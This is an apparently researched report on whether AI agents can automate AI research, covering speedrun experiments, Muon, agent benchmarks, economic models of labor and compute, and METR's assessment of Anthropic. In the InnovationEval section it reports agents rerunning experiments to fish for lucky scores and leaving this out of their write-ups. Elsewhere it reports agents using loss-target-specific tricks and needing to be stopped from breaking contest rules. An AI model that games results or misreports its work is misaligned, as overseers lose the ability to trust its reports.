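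Up to the 19th record, in January 2025, each 1 percent improvement cost only about $200 of labor, and contributors were mostly importing methods that others had already invented. The later records cut training time by another 57 percent, equivalent to 84 successive cuts of 1 percent, although no single change saved more than 8 percent. Each of those 1 percent cuts took about 16 hours of labor, or $2,500. METR was surprised that this cost hardly rose while training became twice as fast. The estimate is rough and probably too low, because it leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and much of their background thinking, which one contributor put at 500 hours.

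Experiments made up a small part of the cost. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for a combined 25 records. That is about $300 per record, compared with roughly $3,600 per record for labor. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For one record, a contributor spent about 20 hours studying the test text and the model's behavior before forming a hypothesis, then tuned it for three to five hours on one H100. For another, a contributor tried about 30 ideas in three days, and the one that worked saved 3.1 percent.

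### Muon, from 124 million to a trillion parameters

These savings would matter little outside the contest if they disappeared in larger models. The best-known test case is Muon, which Keller Jordan and other contributors developed for the speedrun. The usual training rule, AdamW, scales the adjustment to each parameter separately, while Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters as a unit. The proposed adjustment to a matrix is usually strong in a few directions and weak in the others. Muon evens them out by applying the same formula five times to the strength *x* of each direction:

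*x* → 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵

A direction that starts with a strength of 1 ends at 0.70, and one that starts at 0.1 ends at 0.71. Directions that would get little training under the usual rule therefore get about as much as the dominant ones. The calculation needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics chips do quickly.

In early 2025 Moonshot reported that Muon needed about half as much compute as AdamW to reach the same loss. Its researchers first had to stop the parameters from growing too large in long runs and correct for the different shapes of the matrices. Later that year Moonshot used Muon to train Kimi K2, a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion parameters. In an earlier test run of a model with 53 billion parameters, some of the scores that determine how strongly one token attends to another had risen above 1,000, which can make training unstable. Moonshot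 added a rule that shrinks the parameters that produce these scores whenever a score passes a limit. K2 then trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in its loss.

An idea from runs lasting minutes therefore worked in a model about 8,000 times larger, but only after fixes that contestants could hardly have made, since the problems didn't appear in their small models.

It is less clear how much Muon's advantage shrinks with scale. In 2025, Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford tuned Muon and AdamW with equal care and found a smaller gain than Moonshot had. Methods like Muon were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW at 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Later that year, Shikai Qiu and colleagues found an advantage of about 1.4x at every size from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, as long as they adjusted the training settings correctly as the model grew.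 The advantage quickly vanished when the adjustments were wrong, so poor tuning probably explains some of the apparent decline. All of these models are far smaller than K2, though, so the saving at K2's size remains unknown.

Other promising ideas fail at scale. MiniMax built an earlier model mostly around a form of attention that uses less compute, which had matched ordinary attention on standard tests. In 2025 it said that the larger model had clear weaknesses in multi-step reasoning, and it went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model. The speedrun couldn't have revealed this problem, because it measures one kind of loss at one small size, and a model that small can hardly do multi-step reasoning.

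### What $10,000 of agent research bought

METR used the $2,500 figure to evaluate AI agents. It defined an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and human researchers would achieve the same improvement. The agent does better than humans below that budget and worse above it. The budget includes the cost of both running experiments and running the agent.

METR started six models from the 78th record, a training time of about 86 seconds, and let each spend up to about $10,000 over five days with access to 32 H100s. It then re-ran their solutions many times, because a lucky run can look like an improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no improvement. The best two models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, made training about 1.5 and 1 percent faster, and their expenditure horizons were $3,300 and $2,300. METR estimated that people would have made training about 4 percent faster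 with the full $10,000.

The horizons depend heavily on the assumed price of human research. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall to $120 if people could gain 1 percent for $1,000, and rise to $14,400 if the same gain cost them $10,000. METR's broader conclusion that the agents barely advanced the record doesn't depend on this price.

The agents also used far more compute than people did. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of their costs, so the two best models probably spent $7,000 or more each on GPUs for a gain of 1 to 1.5 percent. People used about $300 of GPU time per record, less than a twentieth as much, and the six human records that METR examined most closely had an average gain of 1.6 percent. METR blames part of the waste on its own setup, which kept all 32 GPUs running, but doubts that a more efficient setup would have produced a much larger speedup.

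GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models. Exceptions included GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that feeds text to the chips. The maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. The rest included tricks that worked only for the exact loss target, such as freezing part of the network just before the run ended.

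An agent that beats people on a budget of $1,000 may not beat them on a budget of $10,000, even if it is run ten times. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that agents can find only the easier improvements, so a second run finds the same ones as the first. Before METR's test, AI contributions to the speedrun had included replacing slow loops with faster library calls, which saved about 1.2 percent, and merging two GPU operations, which saved about 0.9 percent. Both are standard techniques, and both saved far less than Muon's 21 percent.

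### Longer searches from easier starting points

Agents seem to do much better when they start from a program that people haven't already improved 78 times. The AI company Prime Intellect has run the largest public tests, on a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Contestants may change only the training rule and its settings, including the parameters' starting values.

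In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents ran about 10,000 experiments in two weeks, using 14,000 GPU-hours. The better agent, built on Claude Opus 4.7, reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record they set out to beat. But it had internet access and built heavily on methods that people were publishing at the time. When Prime Intellect accepted only ideas that passed a novelty check, neither agent improved on the baseline. People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what an agent was working on, but sometimes to stop it breaking the rules or to restart it. The Claude agent kept declaring the search finished, while the GPT-5.5 agent never stopped but could spend hours on the same few settings.

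Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) tested 18 models without internet access. Each run had eight H200 chips and started from a tuned program that needed 3,290 steps. By then, people had reduced the record to 2,600 steps. The table shows how much of that gap some of the models closed in their best runs.

| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed | Length of run |
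|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Small differences in the table mean little, since two runs of the same model typically ended about 54 steps apart after a day. Prime Intellect also continued only the most promising runs. Still, Fable 5 was clearly ahead, and the ranking hardly changed when Prime Intellect compared the models after equal numbers of experiments.

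Agents have improved quickly at this task. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025), agents built on the leading reasoning models of the time struggled to reproduce speedrun records even with a detailed description of each change. About a year later, Fable 5 found most of the available gain without help. Still, Prime Intellect saw no fundamentally new method in any of the 153 runs, and every winning ingredient resembled something already in the research literature.

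Nearly all the models had similar ideas, but the better ones ran better experiments. Weaker models rejected a whole family of methods after one unlucky run, or mistook their own bugs for proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique this way. The stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. They also removed components that no longer helped.

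Some agents saved compute through better statistics. Two training runs can give different results only because they started from different random numbers, and this noise can hide a small improvement. Some agents discovered that they could use the same random numbers to test the training code with and without a change. This removes most of the noise, so they can detect smaller improvements with the same number of runs. People who argue that research labor can replace experiment compute have this sort of saving in mind.

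Simulations that took little compute also helped, within limits. Kimi K3 optimized Muon's formula in a small numerical model and found coefficients that made the size of the update almost perfectly even across directions. In a real training run, the new formula did slightly worse than the standard one. In another case, a toy problem helped K3 find a bug in a different training rule and reduce its loss from 4.79 to 3.57, which was still higher than Muon's 3.31.

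Agents do much worse once a program is well tuned. *AutoScientists* (2026) gave a single agent a small training program that a team of agents had already improved through 50 experiments. The agent ran 100 more and found no improvement. This fits METR's result. A company's main training program is presumably closer to the tuned programs than to the baselines on which agents do well.

Early evidence suggests that some of the agents' discoveries still help in modestly larger runs. In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to 100 experiments of ten minutes each on a single GPU. The agents worked toward nine goals, such as using less memory or fewer parameters, and one search reduced the model from 50 million parameters to 13 million while meeting a slightly relaxed quality limit. Chen and colleagues then had an agent combine the discoveries and trained the resulting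 model for an hour. Its loss was 2.544, compared with 2.617 for the original program with the same compute. The gain is useful, but an hour on one GPU is still a very small run.

### Rediscovering a published method

Speedruns reward many small improvements to a fixed program, but a frontier company also needs new methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether agents could find a new method. Its evaluation for Epoch AI, InnovationEval, gives an agent the problem from a recent human-authored paper the agent has never seen, then compares the agent's improvement over a strong baseline with the paper's improvement.

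The first version uses a single paper, on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning on programming tasks, a model is trained only on whether each attempt succeeded. SDPO also uses written feedback, such as an error message. The model in effect acts as its own teacher by turning that feedback into a detailed signal about what it should have written.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Its version trained much more slowly, so at equal training time it achieved 15 percent. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Neither model made this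 clear in its write-up, so Owen and Bye had to check every result by hand.

Some of the models tested already had access to the answer, a method called SDPO. GPT-6 Astra had probably seen the SDPO paper in training and partly rebuilt the method, which gave it the highest score of any model, though this was still below the paper's. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also fell short when given the paper's full text. The agents therefore had trouble both finding good ideas and making them work.

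The 15 percent comes from one problem, and another paper could have given a very different number. The comparison is also harsh because SDPO is a published success, and many human teams with the same problem and 3,000 GPU-hours would probably have failed to match it too. Owen and Bye plan to add more papers.

### Ideas, judgment or compute

Two papers disagree on whether compute is the bottleneck for automated researchers. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) argues that available compute, rather than human researchers' time, now limits the rate of discovery, and reports that its agent was still improving after a week. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) argues that compute is not the bottleneck. METR's results partly support the first view, since the newer models it tested kept making gains as their budgets grew, although each doubling of the budget added only about the same small amount.

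Agents often fail to use the compute they have. In *Auto-Research Arena*, one search system built on GPT-6 Astra used an average of only 15 of the 100 experiments it was allowed, and another used 30. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton report similar behavior in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. For each paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, and GPU time. The papers' authors scored one result 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

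The agent ran hundreds of experiments competently, but it settled on a hypothesis too early, didn't backtrack when a method stopped working, and left much of its time and compute unused. When the researchers repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model spent its whole budget in just over two days, leaving about 100 hours unused, according to R&D World. It also repeated nearly all the other mistakes, so the first agent's software wasn't their only cause.

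Newer tests of judgment show similar results. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had models design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of these evaluations useful. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* describes a November benchmark in which agents had 12 hours and H100 chips for each of 25 research problems, and had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target.

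Agents have similar ideas and budgets, so poor judgment seems to be the main reason some do worse than others. A lack of new ideas may explain more of the gap between the best agents and people. METR found that an original change to the speedrun took people about eight times as much labor per 1 percent gain as an imported one, and agents have so far contributed almost nothing original. Agents also work alone in these tests, whereas at companies such as Anthropic people direct them and can supply the missing judgment.

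All of this evidence comes from problems where experiments need little compute, which makes a shortage of compute hard to detect. An agent that wastes 600 speedrun runs loses a few hundred dollars. If each run were as large as the experiments Moonshot needed to find Muon's problems, the same habits would use up even a big company's compute. Better judgment would therefore be more valuable at a frontier company than in the speedrun, but agents would also have far fewer experiments to learn it from.

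## Spending at four AI companies, 2014–2024: can labor replace experiment compute?

Unlike speedrun contestants, large AI companies face the trade-off between labor and experiment compute at full scale. Each year they decide how much to spend on researchers and how much on chips, and these decisions provide some evidence of how easily research labor can replace experiment compute. Interpreting this evidence requires a formula for how the two combine, and researchers disagree about whether economists' usual formula suits AI research.

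### Two formulas and a ceiling

A production function gives the output from any combination of inputs, such as the number of loaves from a given number of bakers and ovens. Here the output *Y* is the pace of software progress, and the inputs are experiment compute *K* and research labor *L*. All three are scaled to equal 1 today, so *Y* = 5 means software improves five times as fast as it does now.

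One common choice, the Cobb–Douglas function, multiplies the inputs:

*Y* = *K*ᵃ × *L*¹⁻ᵃ

The number *a*, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute matters. If *a* is 0.5, 1 percent more compute or labor speeds up progress by about half a percent. With compute fixed, a hundred times as much labor makes progress ten times as fast, and adding more labor always helps.

The constant-elasticity function has another number, ρ, for how easily one input replaces the other:

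*Y* = (*aK*^ρ + (1 − *a*)*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ). As ρ approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula approaches Cobb–Douglas. When ρ is positive, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. When ρ is negative, they are complements, and fixed compute caps the pace of progress.

For example, if *a* = 0.5, *K* = 1 and ρ = −0.2, the formula becomes *Y* = (0.5 + 0.5 × *L*^−0.2)^−5. As labor grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks toward zero. That leaves 0.5^−5, or 32, so even unlimited labor could make progress at most 32 times as fast. The table gives the results for other values of ρ.

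| ρ | Elasticity | Pace with 10x labor | Pace with 1,000x labor | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Cobb–Douglas) | 1 | 3.2x | 32x | none |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0x | 18x | 1,024x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8x | 10x | 32x |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3x | 3.8x | 4x |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |

Elasticities of 0.83 and 0.67 would be hard to tell apart in most data, but they imply ceilings of 32x and 4x. The ceiling also depends on *a*. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, put *a* at about two-thirds, based on their guess that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of research spending at leading companies. They can use spending shares because, in a competitive market, a company that keeps its costs down spends on each input in proportion to how much a little more of it would help. With *a* at two-thirds, the ceiling for ρ = −0.2 falls from 32x to less than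 8x. Even under Cobb–Douglas, a thousandfold increase in labor would then speed up progress only 10x instead of 32x.

### What the four companies bought

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates the elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. It uses 27 observations between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. (The periods it lists for the four companies add up to only 25.)

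Over that decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. A company that can easily replace labor with compute should have responded by buying far more compute per employee. A company that needs the two in fixed proportions should hardly have responded. If companies minimize their costs, the constant-elasticity function implies:

ln(*K*/*L*) = σ × ln(*w*/*r*) + constant

Here *w* is the average wage, *r* is the price of compute and σ is the elasticity. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, a company would buy about 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and compute's share of its budget would fall. With an elasticity of 2, it would buy four times as much per employee, and compute's share would rise.

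Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which makes labor and compute strong substitutes. But larger frontier models may require larger experiments, so they fitted a second model, in which labor combines with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. They measured this number by dividing experiment compute by training compute. The estimated elasticity in this model was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the margin of error includes zero, which would mean labor can't replace experiments at all.

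They also tried other samples and methods:

| Data or method | Elasticity, compute model | Elasticity, frontier-experiments model |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onward (16 observations) | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 (23 observations) | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only (11 observations) | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

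The checks differed more than Whitfill and Wu suggest when they call all the results qualitatively similar. The compute model's estimate of 0.89 is below 1, which makes the inputs weak complements, although its margin of error includes 1. The estimate of −0.77 for recent years is so far outside the possible range that it casts doubt on the data or the model.

### Why the estimates disagree

The same spending supports different conclusions under the two models. Compute became cheaper per unit relative to a researcher, and companies bought so much more of it that it took a growing share of their budgets, as buyers do when one input can replace another. But training runs grew faster than compute got cheaper, so a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. If companies need these experiments, they spent a growing share of their budgets on an input that was getting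 more expensive, which suggests that researchers couldn't replace it.

A more basic problem is that companies don't publish their experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu added up the estimated training compute of each company's known models and assumed that experiment compute was one-third of that total for every company in every year. They took this ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Because the ratio is fixed, the data can't show a company cutting back on near-frontier experiments as they become more expensive, which is what a company replacing experiments with labor would do. The low estimate is therefore partly a result of the assumption, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the assumption could make the estimate badly wrong.

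The assumed amounts are also far too small. If they were right, OpenAI would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP for experiments in 2023 and 2024 together, which would cost about $30 million. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to work other than final training runs. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute that year, so about $4.5 billion went to such work. The method relies only on changes, so an error of this kind would be harmless if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it was.

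The other data are rough too. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The method also assumes that companies can hire as many good researchers as they want at the going wage. One critic guessed that Anthropic would gain more from doubling its researchers than from doubling its GPUs, although it spends more on GPUs. If so, its spending is a poor guide to which would help its research more.

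Whitfill and Wu have said they would choose the frontier-experiments model if they had to. They reason that if the compute model were correct, adding training compute to it shouldn't have changed the estimate. But if both models are wrong, the addition could have made the estimate worse. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including both Whitfill and Wu, called the findings "inconclusive". Chan and colleagues still cite them for the view that a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

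The companies have also changed a lot since the data ended. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

### Can factory data describe AI research?

Before this study, the debate relied on estimates from other industries. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who cataloged DeepSeek's methods) argue that a software intelligence explosion would soon run short of compute. They cite a 2014 estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, they say, the acceleration would end before software became even ten times as efficient.

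The formula alone doesn't imply this claim. With *a* = 0.5, an elasticity of 0.7 limits the pace of progress to about five times today's. If efficiency now triples every year, progress at five times that pace would multiply efficiency by 3⁵, or 243, in a year. The claim must also depend on new ideas becoming harder to find, so that progress slows again once extra labor stops helping.

Erdil and Barnett also compared software fields and found that AI had the fastest growth in both experiment compute and efficiency, each around three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute matters, but they note that it doesn't show how far labor could replace it. Writing in early 2025, before AI agents were doing much research, they add that software libraries and AI coding tools had already automated much of programming without dramatically speeding up research. They call all of this evidence low-quality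 and accept that the elasticity in AI research could be 1 or more.

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson replies that such estimates typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied only about twofold, while automated research could raise the ratio of labor to compute by many orders of magnitude. Factory data also show what happens when a company hires more workers, but not when its workers become much smarter or think much faster. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers compared a company whose researchers were all as good as its median employee with one where all were as good as its best. Their median guess was that AI progress would be six times as fast in the second. The survey is small and records only opinions, but it concerns improvements in researcher quality, which the factory estimates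 leave out.

Smarter researchers could also choose better experiments, run them at smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory has no real equivalent for this. Davidson adds that estimates of the elasticity tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganize around the input they have most of. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days or weeks if reorganizing takes mostly thought. But if researchers need large training runs to find out which small experiments they can trust, reorganizing would also take compute.

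Davidson also questions whether near-frontier experiments can be the bottleneck. Over the previous decade, he says, training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell significantly. If they were essential, he argues, software progress should have slowed. This is a reasonable objection to an elasticity near zero, but it relies on measurements of software progress too imprecise to rule out a slowdown, and some of the measured progress came from scaling up older ideas such as the transformer.

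Davidson concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up progress by less than 10x. The range therefore depends largely on his intuition about what the formula is supposed to predict, and he says that a skeptic could accept a low limit on the speedup. With 1,000 times as much labor, the pace is 10x at one end of his range and 32x at the other, so he understates the difference when he says that the exact value matters little until labor has grown by around five orders of magnitude.

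His overall forecast includes a substantial chance of a bottleneck. He gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware, despite limited compute.

### Running the formula backward

Ryan Greenblatt objected to the formula itself. He imagined a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who is as capable as a typical AI company employee but thinks a tenth as fast. If Bob set his own inputs to 1 and used *a* = 0.5 and ρ = −0.5, he would conclude that adding billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress at most fourfold. Real AI companies are clearly far more than four times as fast as Bob. The formula also implies, equally absurdly, that if today's researchers had only an abacus, modern chips would speed up their work at most fourfold.

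Davidson replied that *a* should not be 0.5 in both worlds. A value of 0.5 means that a little more labor and a little more compute would be about equally useful. He thinks this is roughly true today, since companies pay top researchers very high salaries and researchers keep asking for more compute. Bob can't use the chips he has, so in his world almost all the benefit would come from more labor. If *a* is set once, using today's inputs, the formula sensibly predicts almost no progress in a world with almost no compute.

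Historical growth in compute and labor provides a harder test. Greenblatt estimates that the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years after AlexNet, while labor grew by three or four. If the two inputs were equally important in 2012 and ρ is −0.4, close to the manufacturing estimate, the formula predicts that companies should now spend less than 3 percent of their research budgets on compute, because it has become so plentiful relative to labor. They actually spend most of their budgets on it.

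Davidson found this a compelling argument against the simple formula, and said it moved him further toward values of ρ above −0.2. But he thinks the objection is weaker if the formula uses the number of near-frontier experiments instead of compute. That number has stayed about the same or fallen slightly, while labor, adjusted for quality and duplicated effort, has grown perhaps tenfold. Both inputs could then still be scarce. This version also explains why companies spend so much on compute, since they need more of it every year just to run the same number of near-frontier experiments.

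Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, make a related argument that doesn't need a formula. They compare three imaginary companies, each with the same total compute of about 10 million H100-years:

| Company | Researchers | Time available | H100 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlowCorp | 800 of typical quality | 1 week | 500 million |
| NormalCorp | 4,000, much like today's | 1 year | 10 million |
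| AutomatedCorp | 200,000, each as good as the world's best 100 | 50 years | 200,000 |

Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that AutomatedCorp should then achieve much more than NormalCorp, because it would be a strange coincidence if the benefits of better and faster researchers ran out at about the level of today's human researchers.

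A good objection in the LessWrong discussion of *Slow corporations* is that the comparison may exaggerate how much labor matters in the long run. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per researcher, and nobody today knows how to use that many. If AI research had always had this ratio, people would have automated far more of the testing, and SlowCorp would do better. Some of its weakness therefore comes from the sudden change in the ratio.

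Davidson again raised the possibility that only near-frontier experiments count. Greenblatt answered that an automated company could stop enlarging its frontier models, design everything for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP, and run many experiments close to that size. He estimated that the company would give up perhaps a thousandfold increase in training compute, equivalent to a bit over four years of algorithmic progress. Davidson called the strategy plausible. It would fail if some important ability or method only works in larger models. Reasoning training, for example, would probably have looked useless on a model the size of GPT-2.

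Another participant guessed that developers usually test new training methods with at least 1 percent of the final run's compute. Greenblatt replied that smaller experiments must have some value, because developers still use transformers and mixture-of-experts designs, which came from smaller experiments years ago. The other participant agreed that old gains last, but argued that finding new ones takes more and more resources. Muon fits both views, since it came from tiny runs but needed fixes that Moonshot could find only in larger ones.

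### When better software increases both inputs

The constant-elasticity function describes how inputs combine at one moment. A software intelligence explosion also depends on how each improvement affects later research. An alternative model keeps the stock of chips constant and follows software efficiency, *A*, over time. In simplified form:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*k* + *l* − *d*)

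Here *k* is how much the value of a fixed amount of experiment compute increases as software improves, *l* is how much the contribution of AI researchers increases as software improves, and *d* is how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Progress accelerates if *k* + *l* is greater than *d*.

Suppose research depends equally on labor and experiments, and each doubling of efficiency doubles both the AI workforce and the number of useful experiments. Then *k* and *l* are each 0.5, and progress accelerates if *d* is below 1. But if a useful experiment must use compute in proportion to the newest training run, *k* is zero, and progress accelerates only if *d* is below 0.5.

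This model multiplies labor and experiments together, as Cobb–Douglas does, so it assumes there is no ceiling. A version that used the constant-elasticity function could include one. Even then, the ceiling would matter only if labor grew faster than the number of useful experiments. If better software doubled both, neither would limit the other, even if they were poor substitutes. In Whitfill and Wu's model, software improvements increase only labor. If labor and experiments are complements, the model therefore allows an explosion only if a constant number of human researchers could also have caused one, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

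Researchers could measure *k* by testing how well results from small training runs predict those from large ones. Ho and Whitfill recommend such tests, but only a few companies have enough compute to run them at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomized trials of labor and compute. These would be cheaper with AI labor than with human labor, because a company could change the number of agents on a project without reassigning staff.

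## Anthropic, 2025–2026: faster research with AI labor and more chips

Without such trials, the most direct evidence of what AI labor does for frontier research comes from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. In November 2026 METR published its findings from eleven weeks inside the company. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that most of the speedup was due to AI. But Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing, and researchers disagree about how much of the speedup came from the additional chips.

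### What METR saw

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on access from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic during or before the access period and declined it. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

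Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to separate the effects of labor and compute. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers go faster. Readers therefore have to take METR's most important judgments largely on trust.

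The evidence that METR could publish relies mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models and dated each one by when most employees got access to it.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
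|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| Other ways of analyzing the benchmarks | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4x |
| METR's overall judgment, with the redacted evidence | About 2x, but 1.3x or 3x would not be surprising |

The 1.9x estimate means that Anthropic made about two years of progress in one. The 95 percent interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, so the range from 1.1x to 2.9x better shows how much uncertainty the benchmarks leave. Brinsa reports that this range comes from different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, and that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

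METR offers two explanations for the 1.4x figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the speedup is larger than 1.4x. METR's team did not all agree on the overall judgment, which covers only well-specified tasks.

Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. Its public report in August described a significant speedup from AI that had not yet reached 2x. A private version put the central estimate just below 2x, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97x. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no lasting change in pace. Adding the newest internal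 models made a lasting change look more likely and raised the estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup, although *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Mythos Preview, had suggested that Anthropic might simply have trained an unusually large model. METR thought that factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the speedup. It called this judgment substantially uncertain. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

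### How much labor a doubling requires

If AI doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra is a researcher at METR but did not work on the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Effective compute grows through both training compute and software progress. Suppose each normally triples it every year, so that it grows ninefold. At twice the pace, it would grow 81-fold in a year. If training compute still contributes only 3x, software has to contribute the other 27x, which is three years of normal software progress in one year. The multiple is smaller if software normally contributes more than training compute does. Cotra estimates a multiple of 2.5x to 3x, then widens the range to 2x to 3x because the size of the speedup and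 AI's share of it are both uncertain.

That range may be slightly low. If compute grows 4.5x a year, near the historical rate for training compute, software progress would have to be 2.7 times as fast as normal if efficiency normally grows 10x a year, and 3.4 times as fast if it normally grows 3x. All these figures assume that a point on the index always represents the same multiplication of effective compute.

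Cotra estimates the research labor required using a Cobb–Douglas function that weights labor and experiment compute equally. If experiment compute grows only at its usual rate, labor has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so making software progress 2x to 3x as fast takes 4x to 9x as much effective labor.

Those figures apply only at the beginning, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old rate, so the contribution from AI has to keep rising to maintain the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary speedup in labor may be about 10x.

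Cotra calls this figure very uncertain, and other assumptions can give much higher ones. In the rough calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, staff, experiment compute and software efficiency normally triple each year. Under Cotra's formula, this implies that every doubling of efficiency makes further progress twice as hard. If the pace of software progress doubles, the required labor starts at 4x and reaches 10x after five months. If the pace triples, the required labor starts at 9x and reaches 56x. Few people at Anthropic would claim a 56-fold speedup, so if the calibration is roughly right, either the true acceleration is toward the low end of METR's range or something besides labor contributed to it.

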